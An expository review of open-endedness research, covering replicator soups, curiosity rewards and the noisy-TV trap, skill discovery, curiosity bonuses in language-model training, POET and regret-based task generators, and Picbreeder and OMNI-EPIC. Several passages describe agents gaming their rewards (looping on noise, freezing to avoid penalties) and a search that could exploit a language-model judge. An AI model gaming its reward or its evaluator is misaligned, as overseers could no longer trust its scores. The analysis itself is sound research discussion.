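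The standard objection is that a system can pass the test and still look dull, because the counters record how long something lasts, which is a poor guide to whether it is interesting. In a world where every organism carries a whole number and the larger number wins every fight, mutants with larger numbers would keep arising and spreading faster than drift allows. New activity would never stop, but an observer would see only larger numbers replacing smaller ones.

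Geb's own results partly support the objection. In 2019 Channon tested whether its most complex organisms could keep getting more complex. They reached a ceiling when he enlarged only the world or only the maximum number of neurons. When he enlarged both together, he found no ceiling, but complexity grew only with the logarithm of the size. Such growth can continue forever in principle, but an observer may see very little of it. If each doubling adds one unit of complexity, for example, ten more units require a world that can hold about 1,000 times as many organisms.

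Dolson and colleagues replace the single verdict with four measures, called MODES, all calculated after filtering out types whose descendants soon die out. They measure change by counting types that were absent at the previous check, novelty by counting types never seen before, and ecology by Shannon entropy. For complexity, they use the value for the most complex type, such as the number of instructions it cannot lose without harm.

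For example, suppose types A and B pass the filter at the first check, B and C at the second, and A and C at the third. At the third check, A returns, so change is 1 and novelty is 0. If A has 20 useful instructions and C has 35, complexity is 35. If they have equal shares, entropy is 1 bit. A Tierra run full of short hosts and parasites would probably score high on ecology and low on complexity, which is a fairer description than a single pass or fail. None of the four scores measures whether a new type is worth having, so the objection about dullness applies to MODES too.

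### Chromaria and the conditions for open-endedness

In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions that they thought any open-ended system must meet:

- Organisms must pass a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the criterion must not be trivial.
- New organisms must create new ways of passing it.
- The organisms themselves must decide how and where they interact with the world.
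- There must be no limit in principle on how large and complex they can become.

They designed Chromaria around these conditions. To meet the criterion, a creature must plant itself on ground that matches its colours. It then stays there, and its colours become part of the ground on which later creatures can plant. Unlike minimal criteria novelty search, Chromaria does not rank the creatures that pass.

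The ten runs in which every creature had offspring tested whether the first condition is necessary by breaking it. Selection no longer maintained the skill of planting, mutation gradually destroyed it, and all ten worlds stopped changing. This is good evidence that Chromaria needs a criterion, but weaker evidence about other systems. It also doesn't show that meeting all four conditions is enough. Tierra arguably meets the first two, since copying oneself is hard and parasites found a new way to do it, yet it has trouble sustaining novelty.

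### Replicators from random code

Ray and the designers of Avida wrote their first organisms by hand, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with random bytes. Their main "soup" held 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a minimal programming language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. At each step, the computer picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result for a limited time and split it in half again. There was no fitness function, but programs could overwrite their own code and each other's, so a program that copied itself over its partner would spread.

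In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected these takeovers by compressing the contents of the soup, because many copies of the same program compress much better than random bytes. They argued that the replicators came mainly from programs modifying themselves and one another. Takeovers were just as common without random mutation. When runs lasted only 128 rounds, takeovers occurred in three of 1,000, so few replicators can have been present at the start.

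*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reached a different conclusion about where replicators come from. The team tested each program directly by running it on random partners through five generations and checking whether enough of its bytes survived. They could then time when the first replicator appeared, rather than when replicators took over. They compared the soup with randomly generated programs.

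| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator (average) |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random, with byte frequencies taken from a soup shortly before takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random, with about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

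The value 64 helps because it can place a program's reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. With this last recipe, random generation needed about one fiftieth as many programs as the soup. (Knierim and colleagues report a 25-fold gain, which is consistent with counting interactions, since each interaction produces two programs to test.) The recipe was fast because people designed it knowing what a replicator needs, and the soup did beat uniform random bytes by a factor of about six. But the result undermines the idea that interaction is an especially powerful way to discover replicators. John Koza had also found self-replicating programs by random search in Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

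But programs that never interact can't take over a soup. Knierim and colleagues also ran soups in which they cancelled any interaction that built up copied pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared but no longer spread. Chance can therefore produce the first replicator, but interaction explains the takeover, when near-copies replace the varied programs in a soup.

The programs that take over are often trivial. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an older system by Walter Fontana, in which functions acted on one another and the whole population often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. In some experiments Fontana had to ban it. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran their own tests with the instruction set of the 8080, an early microprocessor, the replicators always seemed to be the same two bytes repeated, and nothing more complex ever replaced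 them. A version of the language Forth also had a very simple replicator, just one byte long, but the population built on it and soon evolved programs that copied themselves whole.

Replicators did not appear in every language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest replicator Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes. A variant of the language allowed one of 25 bytes. When they put a handwritten replicator into the soup, its copies often took over, but none arose from random code in billions of executions. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator strongly affects whether replicators arise, though other factors matter too.

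Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, asked what happens if such programs can also do something useful. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for a real processor, the Z80, and divided them into 32 niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right answers was more likely to interact with another program, but it still had to copy itself because the system would not copy it.

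The first replicators to spread were long chains of instructions that pushed two bytes at a time into the neighbouring program. They filled all 32 bytes, which left no room for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks fell as they took over. Later, replicators that needed only a few bytes replaced them, and the number of solved tasks rose. The compact replicators took over even without tasks, because they survived mutation better, but tasks made the change much faster.

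Here, becoming more compact made new abilities possible, whereas in Spiegelman's tubes it removed existing ones. The difference is probably that these programs have a fixed length. A Z80 program that frees some of its bytes stays the same length, so those bytes can hold other code.

When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives, survival alone did much worse. A more complicated copying loop consistently replaced the long chains when there were tasks, but without tasks the replacement was still incomplete after ten million rounds. Selection for replication had left the population with a clumsy design even though it could have evolved a better one.

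Giving the programs tasks was not enough to make them solve hard ones. When the niches were completely separate, the programs solved only first-degree polynomials. Concentrating the whole population on one task at a time did not help much, and neither did partial credit for nearly correct answers. The hard tasks became solvable when 5% of interactions were with programs drawn from the whole population. Programs that had solved an easy polynomial could then spread into a niche with a harder one and serve as starting points for solving it. At 50%, performance fell again because there was too much mixing.

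Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the system copied programs automatically. In that version, most runs reached a given task from the same earlier task, whereas programs that had to copy themselves reached it by more varied routes. But the automatically copied programs solved more of the hard tasks, because they could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic.

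## Learning agents rewarded for surprise

The searches described so far change their candidates by random mutation. Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent, usually a neural network, by making an action more likely when a reward follows it. The reward normally comes from outside the agent, like the score in a video game. Curiosity methods replace or supplement it with a reward for the agent's prediction errors, so the agent gets the most reward where its predictions are worst. Whether this leads to useful exploration depends on why the predictions fail.

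### Prediction error as a reward

A curious agent has a second network, the forward model, which predicts what the agent will observe after each action. It usually predicts a short list of features rather than every pixel on the screen. If x is the current observation, a the action and x′ the next observation, the reward is the squared distance between the prediction f and the actual features φ:

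r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Suppose an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, and it has two buttons. One always opens a door, which the features record as 1. The untrained model predicts 0, so the first press earns 1. If training halves the error each time, the next presses earn 0.25, 0.06 and so on, and the total stays below 1.34. The other button tosses a coin, recorded as 0 or 1. Even the best prediction, 0.5, is off by 0.5 every time, so each toss earns 0.25 however long the agent trains. From the third press on, the coin button earns more reward per press than the door button.

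Games contain few such coins, and curiosity does well in many of them. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They hid the score and the signal that a game had ended. With the better of two kinds of feature, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. Random play is a weak baseline, but some agents did much better. One, trained on 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. at once, discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses.

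Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents score well partly because game designers tend to put new sights along the route to success. In Breakout, for instance, hitting bricks scores points and also leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks. When seeking novelty doesn't raise the score, as may be the case in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent can do worse than one that plays at random.

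### The noisy TV

To test the effect of pure noise, the same team built a maze with nine rooms and a single reward at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it consistently. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, so the experiment doesn't show what curiosity alone would have done.

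The same trap appeared by accident in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which tested agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. In the version used, the game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random. The agent with a forward model ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because near a doorway it could not predict which room it would be in after the next step. It averaged 400 points, while the same training algorithm without any curiosity averaged 2,497. In another game, Venture, the curious agent did better, scoring 1,712 points while the other scored none. The curiosity reward therefore helped the agent avoid one kind of collapse in Venture but caused another in Montezuma's Revenge.

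### Remedies, and where they fail

One remedy is to predict only what the agent can affect. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) trains the features on a separate task, inferring the agent's action from two successive observations. A light that flickers regardless of what the agent does doesn't help with this task, so the features can leave it out. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that the remedy fails if the agent holds the television's remote control, because the noise then depends on an action. The television in the maze slowed agents with these features too.

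Random network distillation (RND) changes what the agent has to predict. It trains one network to reproduce the output of a second, the target, whose random weights are fixed. The agent's reward is the first network's error on each observation. The target always gives the same output for the same input, so once the first network has trained on heads and tails often enough, flipping the coin earns no reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the average human player.

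RND makes what the network must predict deterministic, but the input can still be random, so a television that never shows the same picture twice can keep supplying unfamiliar observations. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that RND's reward also eventually disappears, because the trained network learns to match the target everywhere.

RND agents also often fell into a loop once they had collected all the points they could get reliably. They kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments kept earning reward because they stayed rare in the agents' experience. The agents seldom saved keys for the last two doors of the level, since opening nearer doors gave an immediate reward.

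The oldest remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, soon after his original curiosity reward ran into the noise problem. It was hard to compute efficiently, which is partly why the 2018 team preferred RND. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still call robust exploration around noise an open problem, and offer a cheaper version of learning progress. A separate network estimates how large the forward model's error was before its latest update:

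reward = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

For the coin, the error is 0.25 before and after, so the reward is zero. For the door, if the error falls from 1 to 0.25, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0025 would give the same reward, so in principle the formula can give too much reward for refining a prediction that is already good.

Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on a simulated car in a valley, counting how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each one visited. A noisy version of the task added a control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table shows four of the methods. The "ensemble" method rewards disagreement among several forward models, which should all settle on the same average when the data is pure noise.

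| Method | Visited without noise | Visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Noise reduced exploration least for the agent rewarded for learning progress, but without noise that agent explored less than the ensemble. Its lead in the noisy version is also well within the spread of the five runs. The clearest result is that the features meant to filter out noise collapsed.

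Rewarding learning progress can fail too. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a network's error can stay flat, or even rise, while the network is still changing in useful ways. A reward based on the change in error is then zero or negative. An agent can also make progress on something that isn't worth learning, like the agent that endlessly rearranges silverware. Even so, systems that invent their own problems often filter them by learnability.

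Better training would not remove all of these failures. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses agents that maximise their rewards perfectly. In its example, an alarm may ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect a machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, which leaves a display switched off, or play with the display, which shows random colours forever. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

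With the probabilities Viteri and colleagues assume, an agent that inspects can expect a total of 3 bits of surprise, however long it runs. An agent that plays keeps getting one bit from every active display step after the first. The researchers prove that rewards for surprise always favour playing in this example, however heavily the agent discounts future rewards. A reward for rarely seen observations also favours playing in runs of 64 steps or more. They show that rewarding the total information gained about which world is real, without discounting, avoids the problem when there are finitely many possible worlds. This reward requires a list of possible worlds with a probability for each, which agents in complicated environments seldom have.

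### Skills that only have to be distinguishable

Unsupervised skill discovery trains a whole set of behaviours without an outside reward. The best-known method, DIAYN, comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*. At the start of each run, the program picks a label z, and the agent acts according to that label. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The method maximises

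H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

where H is entropy, Z the label, S the state and A the action. The first two terms make up the mutual information between labels and states, which measures how much a state reveals about the label. The last term favours random actions within each skill, to push the skills apart. At each step the agent earns log q(z | s) − log p(z), where q is the discriminator's confidence in the correct label and p is the label's prior probability.

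With four equally likely labels, a discriminator that is always certain and right gives a reward of log 4, or about 1.39. A robot could earn this by running in four different directions, and running further would earn nothing extra. It could also earn the same reward by standing still and holding one knee at four slightly different angles, as long as the discriminator can tell them apart.

DIAYN did prevent another kind of collapse by keeping the labels equally likely. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, instead learned how often to pick each label. It favoured the skills that were already the most diverse, so only those got more practice, and it soon used just a handful. DIAYN's simulated robots learned to run, hop and flip, though none of the skills learned by the four-legged "ant" robot made it walk in a straight line.

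Eysenbach and colleagues had warned that distinguishable skills need not be very diverse. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022), Park, Choi and colleagues found that a version of DIAYN with continuous labels taught the ant only to take up poses without travelling. Mutual information stays the same when all the differences between states shrink in proportion, so training tends to find the differences that are easiest to produce.

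Their method, LSD, makes distance count. It learns a map φ from states to points and rewards the agent for moving across the map in the direction z:

maximise (φ(end) − φ(start)) · z, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The constraint prevents the map from making small movements look large. If z has length 1, an ant whose state changes by 0.1 can earn a reward of at most 0.1, while one whose state changes by 10 can earn up to 10.

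Straight-line distance means little between camera images, however, since a small movement can change many pixels. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead measures distance by the fewest time steps needed to get from one state to another. A robot can change its pose in a few steps, but crossing a floor takes many, so travelling brings more reward. In a comparison with 11 earlier methods, only METRA learned varied ways of getting around for a simulated quadruped and humanoid seen through a camera. The floors were coloured so that the images revealed the robot's position, which made the task easier for every method. Curiosity methods, including RND, mostly produced chaotic movement, because joint angles can be combined in endless new ways, much as open space gave novelty search endless new positions to reach.

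Distance-based rewards have their own bias. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) reports that METRA's reward falls to zero for repetitive motions, because they keep returning to where they began. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) combines METRA with a reward for cycles of different lengths. The designer's choice of distance determines which differences matter, as the choice of descriptor does in novelty search.

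### Curiosity in language-model training

Since 2025, researchers have added curiosity bonuses to the training of language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program rewards those with the right final answer. Models trained with this reward alone tend to settle early on a narrow range of solutions, which the bonus is meant to prevent.

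Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward text that the model itself considered unlikely. Their bonus B is the average of −log p over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a solution, where p is the probability the model gave each token. This is risky because the model produces the text that determines its own bonus, rather like an agent with the remote control. Nonsense is very unlikely text, so it would score well. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus:

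total reward = r + ω · min(|r| / κ, α · B)

Here r is the reward for correctness, and ω, κ and α are settings. With κ = 2 and ω = 1, the bonus can't exceed half the size of r, so a wrong answer is still penalized, however strange it is.

Adding the curiosity bonus to a goal raised a four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. This gain depended on removing the bonus later in training. When the bonus kept a constant weight, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus, and the model's behaviour never stabilised.

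Dai and colleagues also tried rewarding rare solutions, using a program that sorted solutions into cells by their overall content and counted how many fell into each. Most fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were little help in identifying new ones.

Other projects restrict the bonus in different ways. *Count Counts* (2025) filters and scales its bonus because rewarding novelty everywhere can lead to aimless exploration. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a bonus only to correct solutions, which excludes nonsense that ends in a wrong answer. It measures surprise with a frozen copy of the model so that the standard doesn't drift as the model changes. A frozen archive harms novelty search, but this method is meant to have a stable target.

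*ExTra* (2026) likewise rewards novelty only among correct solutions, so a model earns no bonus for failing in new ways. This works like the minimal criterion in novelty search and has the same weakness, since the bonus gives no guidance on problems the model never solves. *ExTra* uses a separate mechanism for those.

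## Systems that invent their own problems

A language model learns nothing from mathematics problems it never solves and almost nothing from those it always solves. People who write problems can adjust the difficulty by hand. Some systems instead generate the problems while they train the solvers, and these systems can collapse towards either trivial problems or impossible ones.

In coevolution, two populations evolve against each other. If every solver fails or every solver succeeds, they all have the same score and selection can't favor any of them, which researchers call disengagement. *Caring versus Sharing* found that less harsh adversaries prevented disengagement in a simple matching game by keeping enough variation in the scores.

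### Mazes that at least one robot can solve

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes together with the neural networks that steer robots through them. A network can reproduce if it solves at least one of the current mazes, and a maze can reproduce if at least one of the current networks solves it. Unlike minimal criteria novelty search, the method has no novelty score, archive or behaviour descriptor.

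The rule for mazes excludes impossible ones. If one mutation adds a detour that at least one robot can manage and another seals off the goal, only the first maze has offspring. The rule does allow easy mazes, even an empty room. The mazes still became more complex and more varied within a single run, and the networks continued to solve them. A later version limited how many networks could qualify on the same maze, so the whole population could not rely on the easiest one.

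*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* points out two weaknesses in the method. Once a network has solved a maze, it gains nothing by solving it better. The method also deletes any maze that no current network can solve, even if a network could learn to solve it with a little training. Harder mazes can therefore arise only through drift.

### POET's terrains and walkers

Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley designed POET to fix both weaknesses. It generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a separate neural network for each course. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting and using its motors. Falling subtracts 100 points and ends the trial. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

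POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats four steps:

1. At intervals, it picks terrains whose walkers score at least 200 and makes mutated copies of them, with changes to the stumps, gaps, stairs or roughness.
2. It tests the parent terrain's walker on each copy. A score below 50 means that the copy is too hard for now, and a score above 300 means that it is too easy. POET discards both kinds and gives priority to the most novel of the rest. When there are more than 20 terrains, the oldest ones leave.
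3. It trains each walker on its own terrain.
4. At intervals, it tries the walkers on one another's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

POET does not rank its terrains by a single score, but each walker has an ordinary goal. It is therefore about as objective-free as MAP-Elites, though unlike MAP-Elites it can add new compartments.

The designers took five difficult terrains that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each of them, five times per terrain. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. Most of these walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first dangerous obstacle, a degenerate attractor that the goal score produced because freezing avoids the penalty for falling.

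A second comparison trained the rival method on a curriculum that began on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards a chosen target. The method got as much training as POET had used to solve that target. It often solved the easiest class of targets but fell well short of the harder ones. The hardest class, which the designers call "extremely challenging", had stumps at least 1.2 times as high, gaps twice as wide and ground 4.5 times as rough as a standard benchmark.

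All the targets in both comparisons were terrains that POET had already solved, so any terrain that direct training could master but POET could not would have been left out. The results therefore show that POET solves terrains its rivals don't, but not that it is better at solving a terrain chosen in advance. Its designers accept that it can't guarantee reaching such a target.

The evidence for transfer is sounder because each version of POET in that comparison invented its own terrains. With transfer switched off, POET solved no extremely challenging terrains. In the full version, about half the attempts to replace a resident walker succeeded. One walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground on its knees. A copy of it moved to a terrain with small stumps, where it had to learn to stand up, and later replaced the kneeling walker on the flat ground. After the same amount of training, the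 upright gait scored 349 on the flat ground, compared with 309 for the kneeling gait. Cicala and colleagues needed occasional mixing between niches for a similar reason.

The limits on difficulty also seem to matter. In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) studied a variant of POET that invents levels for a dungeon game. It rejected a level as too easy if an agent pressing buttons at random could win it, and as too hard if a planning program could not. Without these two tests, most of the levels were similar and the agents solved a smaller share of them. In one of these runs, 83% of all transfers of agents between levels were within a single group of similar levels. Only two runs were done without the tests, and both removed the two limits together, so we can't tell which limit was responsible.

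POET also builds its terrains from a short list of obstacles, each with a maximum size, so its novelty has to run out eventually. The follow-up *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

### Why an adversary makes impossible tasks

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points are specific to one walker and one scoring formula. A more general approach is to train a second program, the generator, to find tasks that suit the current agent. The simplest version rewards the generator whenever the agent does badly. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) explains that this fails because the surest way to lower an agent's score is to make the task unsolvable.

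They propose rewarding the generator for the agent's regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best score possible on a level and the score the agent actually gets:

regret = U(best agent for this level) − U(current agent)

where U is the expected score. Suppose the generator can choose among three levels.

| Level | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
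| Winding maze | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Room with the goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A purely adversarial generator picks the maze with a walled-in goal, because the agent scores lowest there. A generator that maximises regret picks the winding maze instead, because no agent could score above zero in the walled-in one, so regret there is zero.

The best possible score is usually unknown. PAIRED, a method by Dennis and colleagues, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. The generator and the antagonist both receive a reward equal to the antagonist's score minus that of the first agent, the protagonist. If quick solutions score more than slow ones, the generator gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to find harder levels.

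In one experiment, the generator could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers capped its strength at first and raised the cap over 300 rounds of training. Once the purely adversarial generator reached full strength, the robot's reward dropped to zero and stayed there, while PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible. In another experiment, agents trained on generated mazes were tested on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with an adversarial generator and none for agents trained on random levels. On a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

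Dennis and colleagues also tested populations of adversaries and agents, their closest approximation to POET, and the resulting levels were about as complex as random ones. This is weak evidence about POET itself, because they left out the limits that keep POET's terrains solvable.

PAIRED estimates zero regret for a solvable level that neither agent has learned to solve, just as it does for an impossible level. Such sparse feedback also makes the generator hard to train. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore drops both the trained generator and the antagonist. Its method, ACCEL, starts with simple levels such as empty rooms. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret, makes small random edits to them, and stores an edited level only if its estimated regret is also high. The agent trains only on stored levels.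 This assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little.

ACCEL's agents solved 53% of trials in mazes far larger than those they had trained on, compared with 25% for a method that also keeps high-regret levels but finds them by random sampling. ACCEL also produced terrains that meet POET's standard for "extremely challenging" without rewarding novelty, so searching for novel terrains is evidently not the only way to reach them. But ACCEL trains a single agent for all terrains, whereas POET trains a specialist for each, and ACCEL's agent solved only 12% of new terrains at the hardest level. It also rarely succeeded on six terrains modelled on ones that POET had solved.

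### How regret stalls

Dennis and colleagues prove that if the generator and the agents reach a point where none of them can gain by changing, the agent's worst regret on any level is as low as it can be. Training may never reach that point, and *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that reaching it can also cause problems.

In Beukman and colleagues' example, the goal lies at the end of either the left or the right arm of a T-shaped maze, and the agent can't see which. The correct arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1, so an agent that guesses at random averages ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. An agent that knew where the goal was would get 1, so the regret is 1 in both versions of the maze, and training can't lower it in both. The other levels are ordinary mazes where reaching the goal gives 0.9. The agent still has plenty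 to learn in them, but regret can't exceed 0.9. A generator that maximises regret therefore ends up offering only the two T-mazes, half the time each, which Beukman and colleagues call regret stagnation.

This problem closely resembles the noisy TV, because in both cases the system counts unavoidable error as a chance to learn. The levels are neither trivial nor impossible, so tests like POET's might not catch it.

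Beukman and colleagues' remedy works in rounds. In each round, once training has settled on the levels with the most regret, the program fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels. The next round uses a new generator that can choose only from the remaining levels. Their agents kept learning in settings where ordinary regret-based training stagnated, but running enough rounds to cover every level is not feasible in practice.

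### What the regret estimates measure

Everything so far assumes that the estimates track regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common estimates on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. One compares the best score the agent has had on a level with the score it currently expects. The other averages the amounts by which results exceeded the agent's expectations. The researchers collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved, and compared each level's estimated regret with the agent's success rate.

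Rutherford and colleagues also calculated what they call learnability, p · (1 − p), where p is the success rate. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. The first estimate did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success. The second correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often ranked as high as useful ones. They suspect that the agent, which sees little of its surroundings, is bad at predicting its own score.

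So methods designed to avoid impossible tasks were drifting towards trivial ones, and agents did much of their training on levels they could already solve. The theory held up, because true regret worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it. In other settings researchers still have to approximate it, and *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) again uses the best score seen so far.

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative is to test the agent on thousands of random levels, keep those with the highest learnability, and train on a mixture of these and new random levels. This method beat ACCEL and the other regret-based methods in four environments, but it probably has two weaknesses. In a very large space of levels, random sampling may hardly ever produce one of suitable difficulty, which is why ACCEL edits levels instead. Learnability also doesn't solve the T-maze problem, because an agent that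 guesses at random succeeds half the time, which gives both T-mazes the highest possible learnability score, 0.25.

### Pictures that people bred without a goal

A task can be just the right difficulty and still be uninteresting. Rearranging silverware, for example, can be suitably difficult, and none of these filters would exclude it. Some systems therefore also judge whether a task is interesting, and in the first of these systems people made that judgment.

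A Picbreeder user sees 15 pictures, chooses the most appealing, and gets 15 new ones bred from it. Each picture comes from a small neural network that NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, mutates and enlarges. People usually tire of this kind of selection after 10 to 20 generations, but Picbreeder users can publish a picture for others to continue breeding. Users bred a recognisable skull in 74 generations and a butterfly in 90, without a shared goal.

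Brian Woolley and Stanley then tried to breed the same pictures on purpose, using the same algorithm but replacing the users with a score for resemblance to the target. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* reports that none of 20 runs reproduced the skull, although each lasted 30,000 generations, about 400 times as many as the users had needed. Lehman and Stanley cite results of this kind to support their hypothesis that, for most ambitious objectives, rewarding progress toward the objective does not lead a search to it.

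The result is striking, but it has the same weakness as POET's comparisons. Woolley and Stanley picked the skull afterwards from everything Picbreeder's users had found, and users told to breed a particular skull might have failed as well. Besides searching without a set goal, the users recognised faces, valued symmetry and pursued whatever looked promising, which brought in a great deal of knowledge that isn't in a resemblance score.

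The same paper tested that kind of knowledge in Lehman and Stanley's deceptive mazes. A person picked promising robots and could then run a short burst of novelty search or ordinary optimisation. This combination was three to four times as efficient as novelty search alone, and eight to ten times as fast in wall-clock time. The gain is large, but the person could see the map and so presumably knew the way out of dead ends.

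In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley trained networks to reproduce the Picbreeder skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting all the weights a little at a time to reduce error, until the output looked almost the same as the original. These networks calculate a colour for each position in the picture, so the researchers could display what each neuron contributes. In the Picbreeder network, neurons corresponded to sensible features such as the skull's symmetry, and changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye. The neurons in the trained networks showed irregular patches, and changing a weight mostly distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' internal structure a "fractured entangled representation" and suspect that large models have it too.

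This undercuts the simplest reading of Woolley and Stanley's result. A search aimed directly at the skull can produce it if the search uses gradient descent. Their result shows only that one evolutionary algorithm failed with one resemblance score.

The cause of the difference inside the networks is also unclear. Mutation built the Picbreeder network piece by piece, and people chose among its relatives at every generation. The other networks had a fixed size from the start, a different training method and a single picture to copy. Training a network to draw one closed mouth does not reward it for representing mouths as things that open. Picbreeder's users saw 15 variations at a time and may have favoured lineages that varied in sensible ways, much as novelty search favours lineages with varied offspring. A fairer comparison would use gradient descent to train a network on the whole series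 of ancestors, one picture after another. The evidence so far covers a few pictures and very small networks, which is far too little to support a claim about large models.

### A language model that judges interest

People are too slow to judge the millions of tasks that a learning agent could attempt. OMNI, the method by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model instead, on the grounds that it has learned from human writing what people find interesting. Agents trained with OMNI did better than agents that chose tasks by learning progress alone or at random. However, the test was fairly easy for the language model, because the dull tasks in Crafter were numbered repetitions that it could recognise from their names.

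*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), by Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and colleagues, removed OMNI's ready-made list of tasks. The system keeps an archive of tasks that the agent has learned or failed to learn. A language model reads some of them, describes a new task in words, and writes the program for a simulated world, including the reward and the test for success. A language model also judges whether the task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in the archive. If it is, an agent trains on it, and the result goes into the archive. The system produced a more varied set of tasks with the archive and this check than without them.

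The search can exploit the judge, as it can any other measure, but three features of the design limit this. The agent's reward comes from the task's program, so it can't get reward by satisfying the judge. The model that proposes tasks isn't trained on the judge's verdicts, so it can't learn from them which tasks will be accepted. The judge also compares each task with the archive, so it should catch a repeated trick if it detects the resemblance.

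These features limit how strongly the search optimizes for the judge's approval, but they don't make the judge more accurate. Training the proposing model to win that approval would make this an ordinary goal-driven search with approval as the score, and we should expect the same exploits that Sims and Krcah found in their searches.

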